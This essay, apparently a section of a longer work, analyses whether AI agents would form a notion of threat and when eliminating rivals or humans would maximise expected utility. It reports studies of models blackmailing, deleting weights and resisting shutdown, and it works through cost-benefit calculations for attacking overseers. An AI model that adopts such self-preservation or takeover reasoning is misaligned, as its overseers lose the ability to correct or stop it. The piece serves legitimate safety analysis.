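The "desperate" direction is closer than "afraid" to the category that the pi program would need. Its score rose in three cases where something might stop the model's task: when its tests kept failing, when it had used up much of its text allowance before finishing a job, and when it read that an executive was about to restrict it. But the score also rose when the model read about a user's eviction notice and the executive's plea to keep his affair secret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, regardless of who feels it, and found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The model can therefore apply the category to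 other people's situations as well as its own.

More fear doesn't simply produce more aggression either. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering the model away from "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail and made the model express fewer moral doubts. Steering it strongly toward "angry" lowered the rate, but only because the model exposed the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage.

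Zhou's experiment shows that a fear direction can change a model's safety judgements. The model assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Without intervention, it marked 27.0 per cent of the 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe, and none of the 28 others. Zhou found a fear direction using emotional scenes that contained no structural damage. Adding this direction while the model assessed the buildings raised the share of unsafe buildings it identified to 75.7 per cent. Subtracting it stopped the model from marking any building unsafe, while a random direction and one for happiness had no significant effect.

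The model had not become better at recognising damage. Zhou separated recognition from caution using two quantities from signal detection theory, which studies decisions made on uncertain evidence:

*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F)  and  *c* = −½ [ *z*(H) + *z*(F) ]

Here H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model catches, F is the share of the others that it wrongly marks unsafe, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The discrimination score *d′* is high when the model tells the two groups apart well, and the criterion *c* is high when the model needs a lot of evidence to mark a building unsafe. Adding the fear direction made the model readier to mark buildings unsafe, lowering *c* by 1.515, from 1.354 to about −0.16. It also made the model slightly worse at telling the two groups apart, lowering *d′* by 0.493, from 1.521 to about 1.03. These figures imply that the model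 wrongly marked 10 of the 28 other buildings as unsafe after the change.

Zhou's results also show that tests for a concept can give conflicting results. Disabling a small set of neurons damaged the model's ability to recognise fear in pictures, but those neurons contributed nothing to the change in its judgments about buildings. The experiment covered only one model and 65 buildings, so it can't show how common this is. Still, finding a system's "fear neurons" might not be enough to find what makes it cautious.

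### Dangers to the model itself

In all these cases, the danger could be to anyone. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared harm to a model with harm to its user. They looked for directions in 25 openly available models from five families, using sentences about pain and controls such as fear, which they treated as threat without harm. They then scored conversations along these directions. The pain direction responded when a user directed harm at the model, but not when the user described suffering. The fear direction did the opposite.

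If this holds more widely, researchers who search for fear in a model may miss how it represents danger to itself. A direction built from human sentences about fear could mostly track the user's troubles. A program that needed to protect its own work might use a different representation, which may not match any emotion word.

Tagliabue and colleagues also steered models as they chose between buttons. When the pain direction was added, or when models were trained to have the same effect, they pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. They did so even when they gained nothing by it. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape pain. Adding a fear direction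 of the same size led to far fewer such choices. An agent that represented a threat to itself and responded to it would be unlikely to delete its own weights, so these results are poor evidence of self-protection, even though the direction is labelled "pain".

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) looked for self-preservation directly by extracting a direction for it from three open models with about eight billion parameters each. The average score along this direction was higher in responses where the model took a risky option under pressure to survive than in those where it took a safe one. This correlation meets only the standard of association. The score might reflect talk of survival in the risky responses rather than whatever led to them.

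### Whether different minds form the same categories

Language models share many human categories, and AlphaZero shares some. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would explain this overlap. Under the hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some abstractions so useful that a wide variety of minds will arrive at them. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction and drops the rest. For example, "the king is exposed" summarises many arrangements of chess pieces. If "threat" is a natural abstraction, a machine could develop the category without being taught it, and people could recognise it when they found it.

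AlphaZero is better evidence for this view than language models are, because it learned without human examples. The values it implicitly placed on the pieces settled close to those in chess manuals, and when McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, the concepts developed in much the same way. Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain direction in all 25 of their language models, but all 25 learned from human writing and may have copied the category rather than discovered it.

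AlphaZero also provides evidence on the other side. Probes could barely detect some human concepts in it, many of them about pawns, and the concepts that the grandmasters had to learn had no human counterpart. *Natural Abstractions* summarises Wentworth's research programme and formally proves several of its theorems, but criticises the programme's progress and methods. The post *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and notes that its argument has much in common with an earlier one that abstractions depend on the observer.

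What counts as a threat depends, by definition, on the observer. AlphaZero and human players evaluate exposed kings in much the same way because they are playing the same game. The pi program and its operator might both have a category for whatever could spoil their plans, but put quite different things in it. The operator might include a burglar who would steal her handbag and leave the computers alone, while the program might include her holiday, during which nobody would replace the disks.

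An agent might also draw the boundaries of the category differently from people. People usually distinguish a danger from a loss that is certain, and an attack from an accident. A program rewarded only for the number of digits it produces each night might have one internal state for everything that slows the count, such as a shutdown, a higher electricity price or a badly written subroutine. It might have another for everything that a backup can repair. A probe trained on human examples of threats would match neither state well. Its accuracy could be low, as it was for Stockfish's "threats" in AlphaZero, even if the program reliably protected itself from all the threats in those examples.

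## How a machine's notion of threat could differ from an animal's

Animals that failed to notice predators left fewer descendants, so living animals have inherited ways of noticing danger and reacting to it. The pi program has no such ancestors, but some of what animals inherited would still be useful to it, because any agent with something to lose has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies acting. Other inherited reactions, such as anger at losing rank, evolved to solve problems the program may never have.

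### Detecting danger without feeling it

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux studied how rats learn that a harmless signal, such as a sound, comes just before something unpleasant. Once a rat has learned this, the signal alone makes it freeze. He and others traced the response to circuits in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that became popularly known as the brain's fear centre. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, rejects that label. He argues that these circuits detect threats and start defensive reactions, while separate circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produce the conscious feeling of fear. When researchers presented threats too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala became active and the body reacted, but the people reported no fear. Patients with amygdala damage could still have emotional experiences under some conditions.

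Some neuroscientists disagree with LeDoux and think the amygdala and nearby regions also produce the feeling of fear. If LeDoux is right, that feeling isn't what makes an animal freeze or run, and a lack of feeling wouldn't in itself make a machine worse at protecting itself. The fear directions that researchers have measured in language models can change a model's behaviour whether or not the model feels anything.

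Evolution also favoured speed. According to *Wired to Connect*, information about danger reaches the amygdala by two routes. The longer one passes through the cortex, which can identify what the animal has seen. The shorter one bypasses the cortex and gives only a crude picture, but lets the animal start reacting before it knows what is there. A program that could check a suspicious log-in within a millisecond would have little use for a crude first reaction, but one that needed an hour might have reason to save its work first.

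Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, divide the circuits behind a rodent's inborn fears into three units, which detect signs of a threat, combine them, and start the response. An engineer could build a machine with the same three stages. But a rodent's inborn fears reflect what endangered its ancestors, whereas what the pi program treated as a threat would depend on what could stop the count. It would have no reason to react to a snake unless the snake could damage its wiring.

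### How much evidence is enough

Animals often react to dangers that aren't there. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why this can be the best policy. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because a detector that missed a real fire would be far worse. In his example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories. Staying does no harm if there is no lion, but does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories if there is one.

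An agent that does nothing loses *p* × L on average, which is the size of the threat. If responding would prevent that loss at a cost of C, which the agent pays whether or not the danger is real, responding is better when

*p* > C / L.

For the lion the threshold is 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. The calculation is the same for any agent whose response uses 1 unit of resources and prevents a loss of 100. Suppose the pi program uses one unit to save its latest digits, a shutdown would otherwise destroy 100 units' worth, and 3 per cent of unfamiliar log-ins lead to a shutdown. If the program saves its work at each of 100 such log-ins, about 97 of the saves will be unnecessary. But all 100 saves together use only 100 units, while doing nothing would lose about 300.

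Nesse's conclusion from the lion example, that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms, is true only of noises at the threshold. If half of the noises that make the animal run have a 1 per cent chance of being a lion and the other half have a 50 per cent chance, about 75 per cent of its escapes are unnecessary. The formula also holds only if the response protects completely. If saving recovered only half of the digits, it would prevent a loss of 50, and the threshold would rise to 2 per cent.

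This reasoning doesn't depend on evolution, so a well-designed machine should also raise many false alarms when its precautions use few resources and its possible losses are large. It might still raise fewer than an animal does. Nesse notes that better information reduces false alarms without making the agent less safe. If the pi program could read the operator's calendar and rule out 90 of the 97 harmless log-ins, it would save its work ten times instead of 100 and be just as well protected. It could also recalculate the threshold whenever saving started using fewer resources. People have less control over their alarms, and some suffer panic attacks, which Nesse describes as emergency responses when there is no danger.

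An agent's response to a threat also depends on whether it counts harm to others. Suppose the program could protect the 100 units by locking everyone out of the data centre for the night, which would take one unit of effort and do 49 units of harm to other people. If it gives their losses the same weight as its own, the total loss is 50, and the lockout is worthwhile only when the chance of a shutdown exceeds 50 per cent. If it is indifferent to them, it counts only its one unit of effort, and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. An agent that doesn't care about others would therefore act on much weaker evidence of danger than a considerate agent would, although it might still save its digits instead if that took less effort.

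This calculation doesn't by itself give the pi program a reason to seek status or revenge. In many social animals the highest-ranking individual eats first, so losing rank can mean losing food. The weather program could outrank the pi program in every respect without threatening it, as long as rank didn't affect who got the processors. An angry person may want revenge even when it can't change what anyone does later. For the pi program, punishing the operator for last night's shutdown would yield no digits unless it changed what she or someone else did later, because expected utility depends only on what can still happen.

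### The coffee robot

Sceptics about AI catastrophe often argue that people who fear a machine takeover wrongly attribute evolved drives to intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, wrote that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. We tend to assume that the two go together because our ancestors were often violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection.

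Steven Pinker argued in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that the fear of robots rests on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to Nietzsche's will to power than to science.

Stuart Russell told an interviewer that a machine sent for coffee would protect itself without any instinct, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He later described a simple mathematical model in a Facebook exchange with LeCun and Zador, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. In the model, a robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it any hatred or desire for power.

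Russell's conclusion follows, but only because the robot in his model loses nothing by pressing the button. Pressing it is a response to danger, so the threshold C / L applies, and when C is zero, any chance of being switched off is enough. Zador's main objection is in effect that C would not be zero, because people would retaliate or would already have built other robots to protect themselves. Suppose the coffee is worth 100 and the human has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robot. The robot then loses 1 on average by leaving her alone. If attacking her carried a 5 per cent chance that someone else would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, it would lose 5 on average by attacking, so it should leave her alone.

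Zador argued that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have countless ways to survive without killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's objection weakens the case for expecting robots to kill, but it does little to weaken the case for expecting them to resist shutdown.

LeCun argued that the coffee robot's reason to survive would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could add new terms to the machine's objective, attack it physically, or build a specialised machine to defeat it. He also thought that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in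 ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing posts simply to maximise clicks, which he took to show that people notice and correct badly chosen objectives. Russell replied that companies already build machines with the wrong objective, and that here a capable company had done so with a very powerful system. The example supports both points, but it can't settle what would happen with a machine that is able to resist correction, because a recommendation system doesn't plan against the engineers who rewrite its objective. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that judged the future by its present goal would have a reason to plan against them.

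By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their first messages suggested. LeCun accepted that designers can't foresee every consequence of an objective and must be able to change it, and Zador accepted that nobody had yet solved the problem of giving machines the right values. Russell agreed that machines need no urge to dominate. He said he was worried about systems that pursue a fixed objective, and he wants people to stop building them. LeCun thought it unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a machine whose objective was disastrous and impossible to change. He also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, which was reasonable in 2019 but is much less so now that companies deploy language models as agents.

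The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated their debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. If so, they disagreed about how much precaution a small risk of catastrophe justifies. With a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a precaution that fully prevented it would be worthwhile if it cost less than a thousandth of the loss. The two sides could agree on the probability and still disagree about what safety measures cost.

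The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a later post in which LeCun kept to his position, arguing that even among people the smartest don't automatically become the boss. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails and to be safe by construction, much as careful engineering makes airliners safe. But Russell's argument is about systems that pursue objectives, so LeCun's confidence depends more on the guardrails than on AI not having evolved.

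### Many values instead of one

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) develops the evolutionary argument further, starting from the fact that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die. Natural selection gave organisms internal checks that reject a bad action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen calls these checks "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. Animals have many of them, including ones for pain, hunger, disgust and attachment, and he denies that they add up to a single utility function. The sound of a cracking twig can make fear dominant, so that an approaching animal flees instead. At other times these concerns restrain one another, so no single one drives the animal to extremes.

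He argues that a capable AI would have to be similarly plural. An agent that judged every action by one overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Chess has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences if there are about 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns, and the real world doesn't limit moves or turns in this way. He says an agent trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to list hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and meteorites as well as every human, and could never finish.

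This shows that no agent can plan perfectly, but an agent doesn't need to plan perfectly to have a single goal. AlphaZero learned chess with winning as its only goal, and it plays extremely well while ignoring nearly all of those sequences, because it learned which moves are worth considering. Heylighen could fairly reply that the world, unlike chess, doesn't have fixed rules. Even so, an agent can deal with a few obstacles without listing them all. Under the threshold, it ignores any danger whose probability is too low to justify a response, which would usually include a termite but not an operator about to switch it off.

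Having several values would change what an agent treats as a threat. If the pi program also cared about the operator's convenience, locking her out would conflict with one of its own values, so it would need stronger evidence of danger before doing so. But more things could then threaten what it valued, such as a thief stealing her handbag. Having many values hasn't stopped people from eliminating their rivals. Heylighen mentions the coups and poisonings among would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings, which he attributes to an evolved drive for dominance that AI lacks.

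Heylighen thinks today's language models are safe from such motives because their goals come from users and their values from human writing. He says that because a model continues a text in plausible ways, there is zero chance that it would propose human flesh as a raw material for paperclips. He may well be right about a request for a factory design. But unethical steps can also be plausible in context, as blackmail sometimes was for the email assistant in Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment. Heylighen acknowledges that a model might blackmail a user's boss to save the user's job, but he expects guardrails to prevent it.

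### Copies and the boundary of the self

An animal has one body and can't restore itself from a backup, so most of its defences protect that body. Software can run in many places at once. Suppose three copies of the pi program do the same work on separate machines, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down on a given night. The night's 1,000 units are lost only if all three stop. If the shutdowns are independent, the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the threat from all the switches together is 1 unit, compared with 100 for a single copy.

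A danger that affects every copy at once doesn't shrink in this way. If there is a 1 per cent chance that engineers will send all three copies an update that makes them stop calculating pi, the threat is 10 units, ten times the threat from the switches. Something similar could be true of a language model, whose many running copies use the same weights. Ending one conversation might not hinder a goal-directed model's goal at all, while retraining the weights could change what every copy does. A person judging by animal standards might expect the model to resist the end of the conversation and accept the retraining.

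This calculation depends on the goal and doesn't require the program to have a view about which copy is "itself". An agent that also valued its own continued existence would need one. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether changing what a model calls "I" changes which events it resists. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the model is. One version of each model learned that it is its file of weights and ends when no copy of those weights exists. Others learned to identify with the running process, the family of related models, the goal or the preferences. A separate model checked that the dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements.

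Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these five things and leave the others unchanged, with no effect on the quality of the work. In a further scenario, the maintainer would shut down the model, delete its weights and hand its job either to an identical system running elsewhere or to an unrelated one:

| What the model identifies with | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end (percentage points) | Accepted an identical replacement (%) | Accepted an unrelated replacement (%) |
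|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no added training) | – | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | +45 | 74 | 18 |
| Running process | +52 | 11 | 5 |
| Model family | +27 | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | +8 | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | +24 | 84 | 13 |

After training, the models that identified with their weights refused much more often to let every copy be deleted, but they usually accepted deletion when an identical copy would carry on. Those that identified with the running process rejected both replacements, since the process would end either way. In most cases, training made the models more willing to accept losing things they didn't identify with, so it didn't make them more protective in general.

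These are answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations. The models had no access to their own weights and nothing to defend. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The results show that a few declarative statements can change what a model says it would resist, but not that it would act accordingly. They also suggest that there is no single answer to what a language model would regard as a threat to itself, because developers can change the answer without mentioning danger.

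### Two routes back to a human-like notion

A machine that never evolved could still acquire an animal's notion of threat, most directly by imitation. Human writing is full of people who fear death, resent rivals and take revenge, and of fictional computers that do the same. A model that learns to continue such texts may respond to a shutdown as a character in them would, even when the response serves no goal. Hao and Ho cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models to claim they were conscious. The models also developed preferences about shutdown, the deletion of their weights and being monitored.

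The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in the newsletter of Human Progress that models which resist shutdown in one test comply in another when the wording changes. He thinks this looks more like sophisticated role-play than a lasting drive. Sensitivity to wording is good evidence against a stable goal of staying alive, but a model that is only playing a frightened computer could still delete a real file. To carry out a long campaign against a rival, though, it would have to keep playing the same part across many different tasks.

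The other route is natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI development already meets the conditions for it, because many developers make many systems with different features, and competition determines which features become common. The paper draws heavily on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Natural selection often favours selfish traits, as when lions kill cubs or chimpanzees attack other communities. In an AI, "selfish" here means any trait that expands the AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the AI's motive. An AI manager that laid off thousands of workers would be an example.

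Selection can turn small differences between programs into large ones. Suppose that companies start with equal numbers of copies of two versions of a program. Each month they remove 10 per cent of the remaining copies of the first version but only 1 per cent of the second, because it is harder to uninstall. After 50 months the second version outnumbers the first by about 117 to 1. No one wanted this result, and neither version needs to represent its own removal for it to happen.

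The sceptics' main reply is that selection can also favour compliant programs, as it would if companies made a point of removing those that were hard to uninstall. Heylighen says that users select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter. Boudry, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, expects no instinct for self-preservation unless people let AI systems evolve through blind natural selection. They are right that people can select against dangerous traits, as breeders have made farm animals tamer. But buyers can select only for what they notice, and some self-protective traits are useful. A trading program that keeps running through power cuts is worth more than one that doesn't, but its owner may find out only later that it also keeps running when she tries to stop it.

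People may also lose some control over selection if AI systems help to build their successors. In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a model prepared training data for its successor and could increase the share that taught one idea of what an AI is. The models they had trained chose to increase the share for their own idea in 67 to 88 per cent of responses. If real systems did this, a lineage that regarded retraining as a threat could pass that view on without any developer choosing it.

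## When elimination would be the best response

A model that regarded retraining as a threat would still have to decide what to do about the engineers. It might tolerate them, hide from them, bargain with them, or make sure they could never retrain it. An agent may eliminate something because it interferes with the agent's goal, because it holds resources the agent wants, or as a by-product of something else the agent does.

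The pi program could delete the weather program because the weather program might seize processors, or because its files take up disk space. It could also run the machines so hot that the weather program's disk failed, without having modelled the weather program. The pi program needs a notion of threat only in the first case, where it acts to prevent interference.

Bostrom's sentence about the pi-calculating machine mentions both threats and resources, while Yudkowsky's remark about atoms concerns only resources. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, uses all three reasons to explain why an AI that was indifferent to people would destroy them. The resource he describes is the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day, so the AI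 would make a one-time gain equivalent to about ten days of sunlight. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would also freeze the Earth, killing everyone as a by-product.

Soares's argument from interference is that people who had made one superintelligence could make another, and that the AI would find taking people apart easier than preparing for whatever they made next. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the AI wouldn't control when a rival might appear, so a young AI might have to act before it was ready.

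What would protect people depends on why an AI would eliminate them. If it only wants to stop them from interfering, they are safer once they can't interfere, but if it wants their resources, their helplessness makes those resources easier to take.

### Comparing elimination with leaving a threat alone

Let U be what the agent gets if nothing interferes. If it leaves the target alone, it expects U − *p*L, where *p* is the chance of interference and L is the loss. If it attempts elimination, it pays a cost *c* whatever happens. With probability *q* it succeeds, and loses the benefits B that the target used to supply. Otherwise it fails and loses F, which covers retaliation and any interference that still follows. Its expected utility is then

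U − *c* − *q*B − (1 − *q*)F,

so elimination beats toleration only if

*p*L > *c* + *q*B + (1 − *q*)F.

The left-hand side is the size of the threat. Even a very powerful agent can't gain more than that by removing something merely because it might interfere. If the agent also wants the target's resources, the left-hand side also includes their value multiplied by *q*.

If an undisturbed night is worth 100 units to the pi program, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the weather program will take half the processors, leaving that program alone yields an expected 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90 units. Trying to delete it would take 3 units of effort and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Success would end the weather program's storm warnings, which are worth 5 units because they help the pi program save its work before power cuts. If the attempt failed, the operator would suspend the pi program for most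 of the night, a loss of 80 units. Attempting deletion therefore yields an expected 100 − 3 − 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 80 = 84.5 units, which is worse than leaving the weather program alone.

The pi program could also give up 4 units of processor time in return for an agreement that cuts the chance of interference to 5 per cent. That yields 100 − 4 − 2.5 = 93.5. But a more capable pi program might succeed 99 times in 100, spend only 1 unit on the attempt, and make its own storm forecasts, so that B is zero:

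| Option | Less capable program | More capable program |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the weather program alone | 90 | 90 |
| Make the agreement | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Attempt deletion | 84.5 | 98.2 |

A better chance of success alone wouldn't have made deletion the best choice. Even if the less capable program were certain to succeed, deletion would yield only 92. The more capable program attacks because it no longer depends on its rival for storm warnings. If it still needed them, it would get 93.25 from deletion and do slightly better with the agreement.

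Soares makes a similar point about animals. People don't kill all the cows, he says, because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow, but the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI would build its own factories and supply chains before removing people's ability to interfere. That order would bring B close to zero before the AI had to give anything up.

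### Conflict without destruction

Two agents can have conflicting goals without either having a good reason to destroy the other. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* gives the example of nation states, whose long-term goals bring them into conflict with some people. That conflict alone doesn't show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. That prediction also needs a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of whoever controls them.

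Svarc argues that instrumental convergence isn't enough to predict destruction because it doesn't specify how far an agent will pursue power or what it will give up to get it, an objection Thorstad also raised. Svarc thinks the prediction would need a much stronger premise, close to the one Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Svarc was criticising, sympathise with his general point but think that the risk from AI may differ in two ways from the present risk of conflict between states. States deter one another because each can seriously damage the other. People may be unable to do much damage to a vastly more powerful AI, which would make F small. They are also considering the next few thousand years, and over that period they see a serious risk that states, too, would cause an extinction-level catastrophe. In reply to Svarc's point about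 instrumental convergence, they add that people might treat AIs badly by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking what their labour produces and frustrating most of their goals. This would raise both *p* and L. If the weather program took half the processors on nine nights out of ten, leaving it alone would yield only 55. Even the less capable pi program would then do better by trying to delete it, unless the pi program could still get the agreement.

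### What greater capability changes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI as choosing between its best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power in ways people did not intend, and its best alternative. He compares this to the choice facing an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live in hiding. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and wants to avoid getting caught.

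These attitudes affect the parts of the inequality that depend on what an agent values. An objection to harming the target adds to *c*, and caring about the target for its own sake adds to B. Greater capability mostly affects the other parts, by raising *q*, reducing the effort an attempt takes, making retaliation less damaging and letting the agent replace what the target supplied.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe focus on an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could almost ignore the possibility of failure and could probably find a route that avoided anything it objected to doing, so it would need only a slight preference for having taken over to attempt it. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have this advantage if progress were very fast, but not obvious, because somewhat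 weaker AIs might already be helping to guard against it and competing projects might not be far behind.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives another reason to doubt that *q* would be high. She attributes human power mainly to the sharing of discoveries over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project needed 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons by itself. Grace recognises that this is less reassuring about a large number of AIs working together.

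But capability can also make elimination unnecessary, as Zador argued when he suggested a force field around the off switch. If the more capable pi program could protect its processors well enough to cut the chance of interference from 20 to 2 per cent, using almost no resources, leaving the weather program alone would yield 99, compared with 98.2 for deleting it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the same point about people in a reply beneath Soares's post. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

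Soares doubts that protection would be so easy, because people would keep trying to subvert whatever system watched them. Another commenter answers that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more energy than the person's own body does. That is a good answer if the AI already has such guards, but an AI that has only just escaped human control might not, and it would be the most threatened by a new rival. So the argument from interference applies best to an AI that could win a conflict but would not yet be safe if it avoided one.

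### How the goal changes the answer

If the pi program needed only 40 units in a night, it could still compute 50 after the weather program took half the processors. L would be zero, so it would have no reason to prevent the interference. But Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared about only one small region of space would have a reason to harvest the universe beyond it. It could use the extra resources to work out how to use its region better and to build stronger defences around it. He expects new resources to become so easy to acquire that gathering more might be justified even with steeply declining returns.

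This means that *p*L in the inequality can be tiny as long as the right-hand side is even smaller. Bostrom's argument therefore works best for uninhabited parts of the universe, where nobody could resist or be useful. An agent with a limited goal has a much weaker reason to attack a planet whose inhabitants might resist or be useful.

Time matters too. An agent in a hurry, like the one fetching milk, has too little time to gather resources, and an agent that discounts the future gives less weight to distant threats. Suppose that the weather program won't interfere for eight years, and that the pi program values each year 20 per cent less than the one before. The threat of 10 units is then worth 10 × 0.8⁸, or about 1.7 units, today. Even the more capable program would lose 1.8 on average by attempting deletion now, so it should wait. But discounting may only postpone the attack, because in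 the eighth year the threat will be worth 10 units again. Bostrom makes a similar point about expansion into space, where an agent that discounts future gains also discounts future costs at the same rate.

A rule against harm makes elimination less attractive. If the more capable program counted deleting another program as a loss of 10, deletion would yield 88.2 and the program would choose the agreement. But the rule also has to cover alternatives to deletion. If the program didn't count canceling the weather program's account as harm, it might do that instead. Carlsmith's AI with many routes to power would have the same kind of choice.

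Aversion to risk can make deletion either less or more attractive. By attempting deletion, the more capable program accepts a certain loss of 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance of losing another 80, in exchange for removing a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. If it judged options by their worst outcomes, it would leave the weather program alone, because it would then have at least 50 units left, compared with 46 under the agreement and 19 after a failed deletion. But if it were only mildly averse to risk, and valued a rise from 25 units to 50 as much as one from 50 to 100, attempting deletion would be as good as a guaranteed 97.4 units, the agreement as good as 92.5, and doing nothing as good as 87.1. This mild aversion increases the advantage of deletion over doing nothing from 8.2 units to 10.3, because deletion removes the more likely loss.

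### Agents that do not maximise

These calculations assume that the agent considers elimination and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Grace argues that a system can pursue a goal without maximising expected utility. No real agent maximises perfectly, and some useful ones might fall very far short. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would usually succeed, but wouldn't look for new methods. Similarly, an AI that worked to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and plan strategy as a person in that job would, without trying to manipulate everyone's brains.

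Grace also thinks that buyers might prefer less single-minded systems if strict maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who try to help the company in unforeseen ways.

We can't use the inequality to predict what a system of fixed responses would do, because such a system doesn't work out whether eliminating a rival would benefit it. If the pi program had a fixed response of ending any process that slowed it down, it would delete the weather program even when it needed the storm warnings and risked suspension.

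Fixed responses are also not enough when people want something that nobody knows how to do. A system that could reliably cure a disease that is now incurable, or win an election against a campaign with its own powerful AI, would have to find methods its makers hadn't foreseen. Some of those methods might involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Carlsmith points out that AI companies are trying to build systems that can run a company or complete a week-long programming project, tasks that require a system to compare plans and stick to one. He thinks existing AI agents meet many of the conditions for seeking power, though not necessarily the condition that seeking power is their best option.

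In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most demand was for systems that merely turn inputs into outputs. That looks less likely now that companies sell AI agents. But her distinction still matters, because an agent that compares many plans doesn't necessarily compare all of them. It might search through hundreds of ways to fix a program without ever considering an attack on a competing program.

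### Whether an AI in power would kill people

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported public warnings from Anthropic researchers that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Such warnings usually combine the probability that AI systems will take power with the probability that they would then kill people. Several researchers have tried to estimate the second probability separately.

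Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He did not put it higher because an AI would gain so little by killing people, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. By his reckoning, a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, so a billionth is $100,000. People spend far more than that on protecting nature and honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI that cared about people enough to give up such a small share of its resources would let them live.

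Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between AI systems. A delay of a few days hardly affects how much AIs can obtain in total, but an AI that waited could lose a large share to rivals that didn't. He thought two other causes were also more likely than simple indifference. A weak AI might kill people to win or to make sure they were no longer dangerous, and an AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

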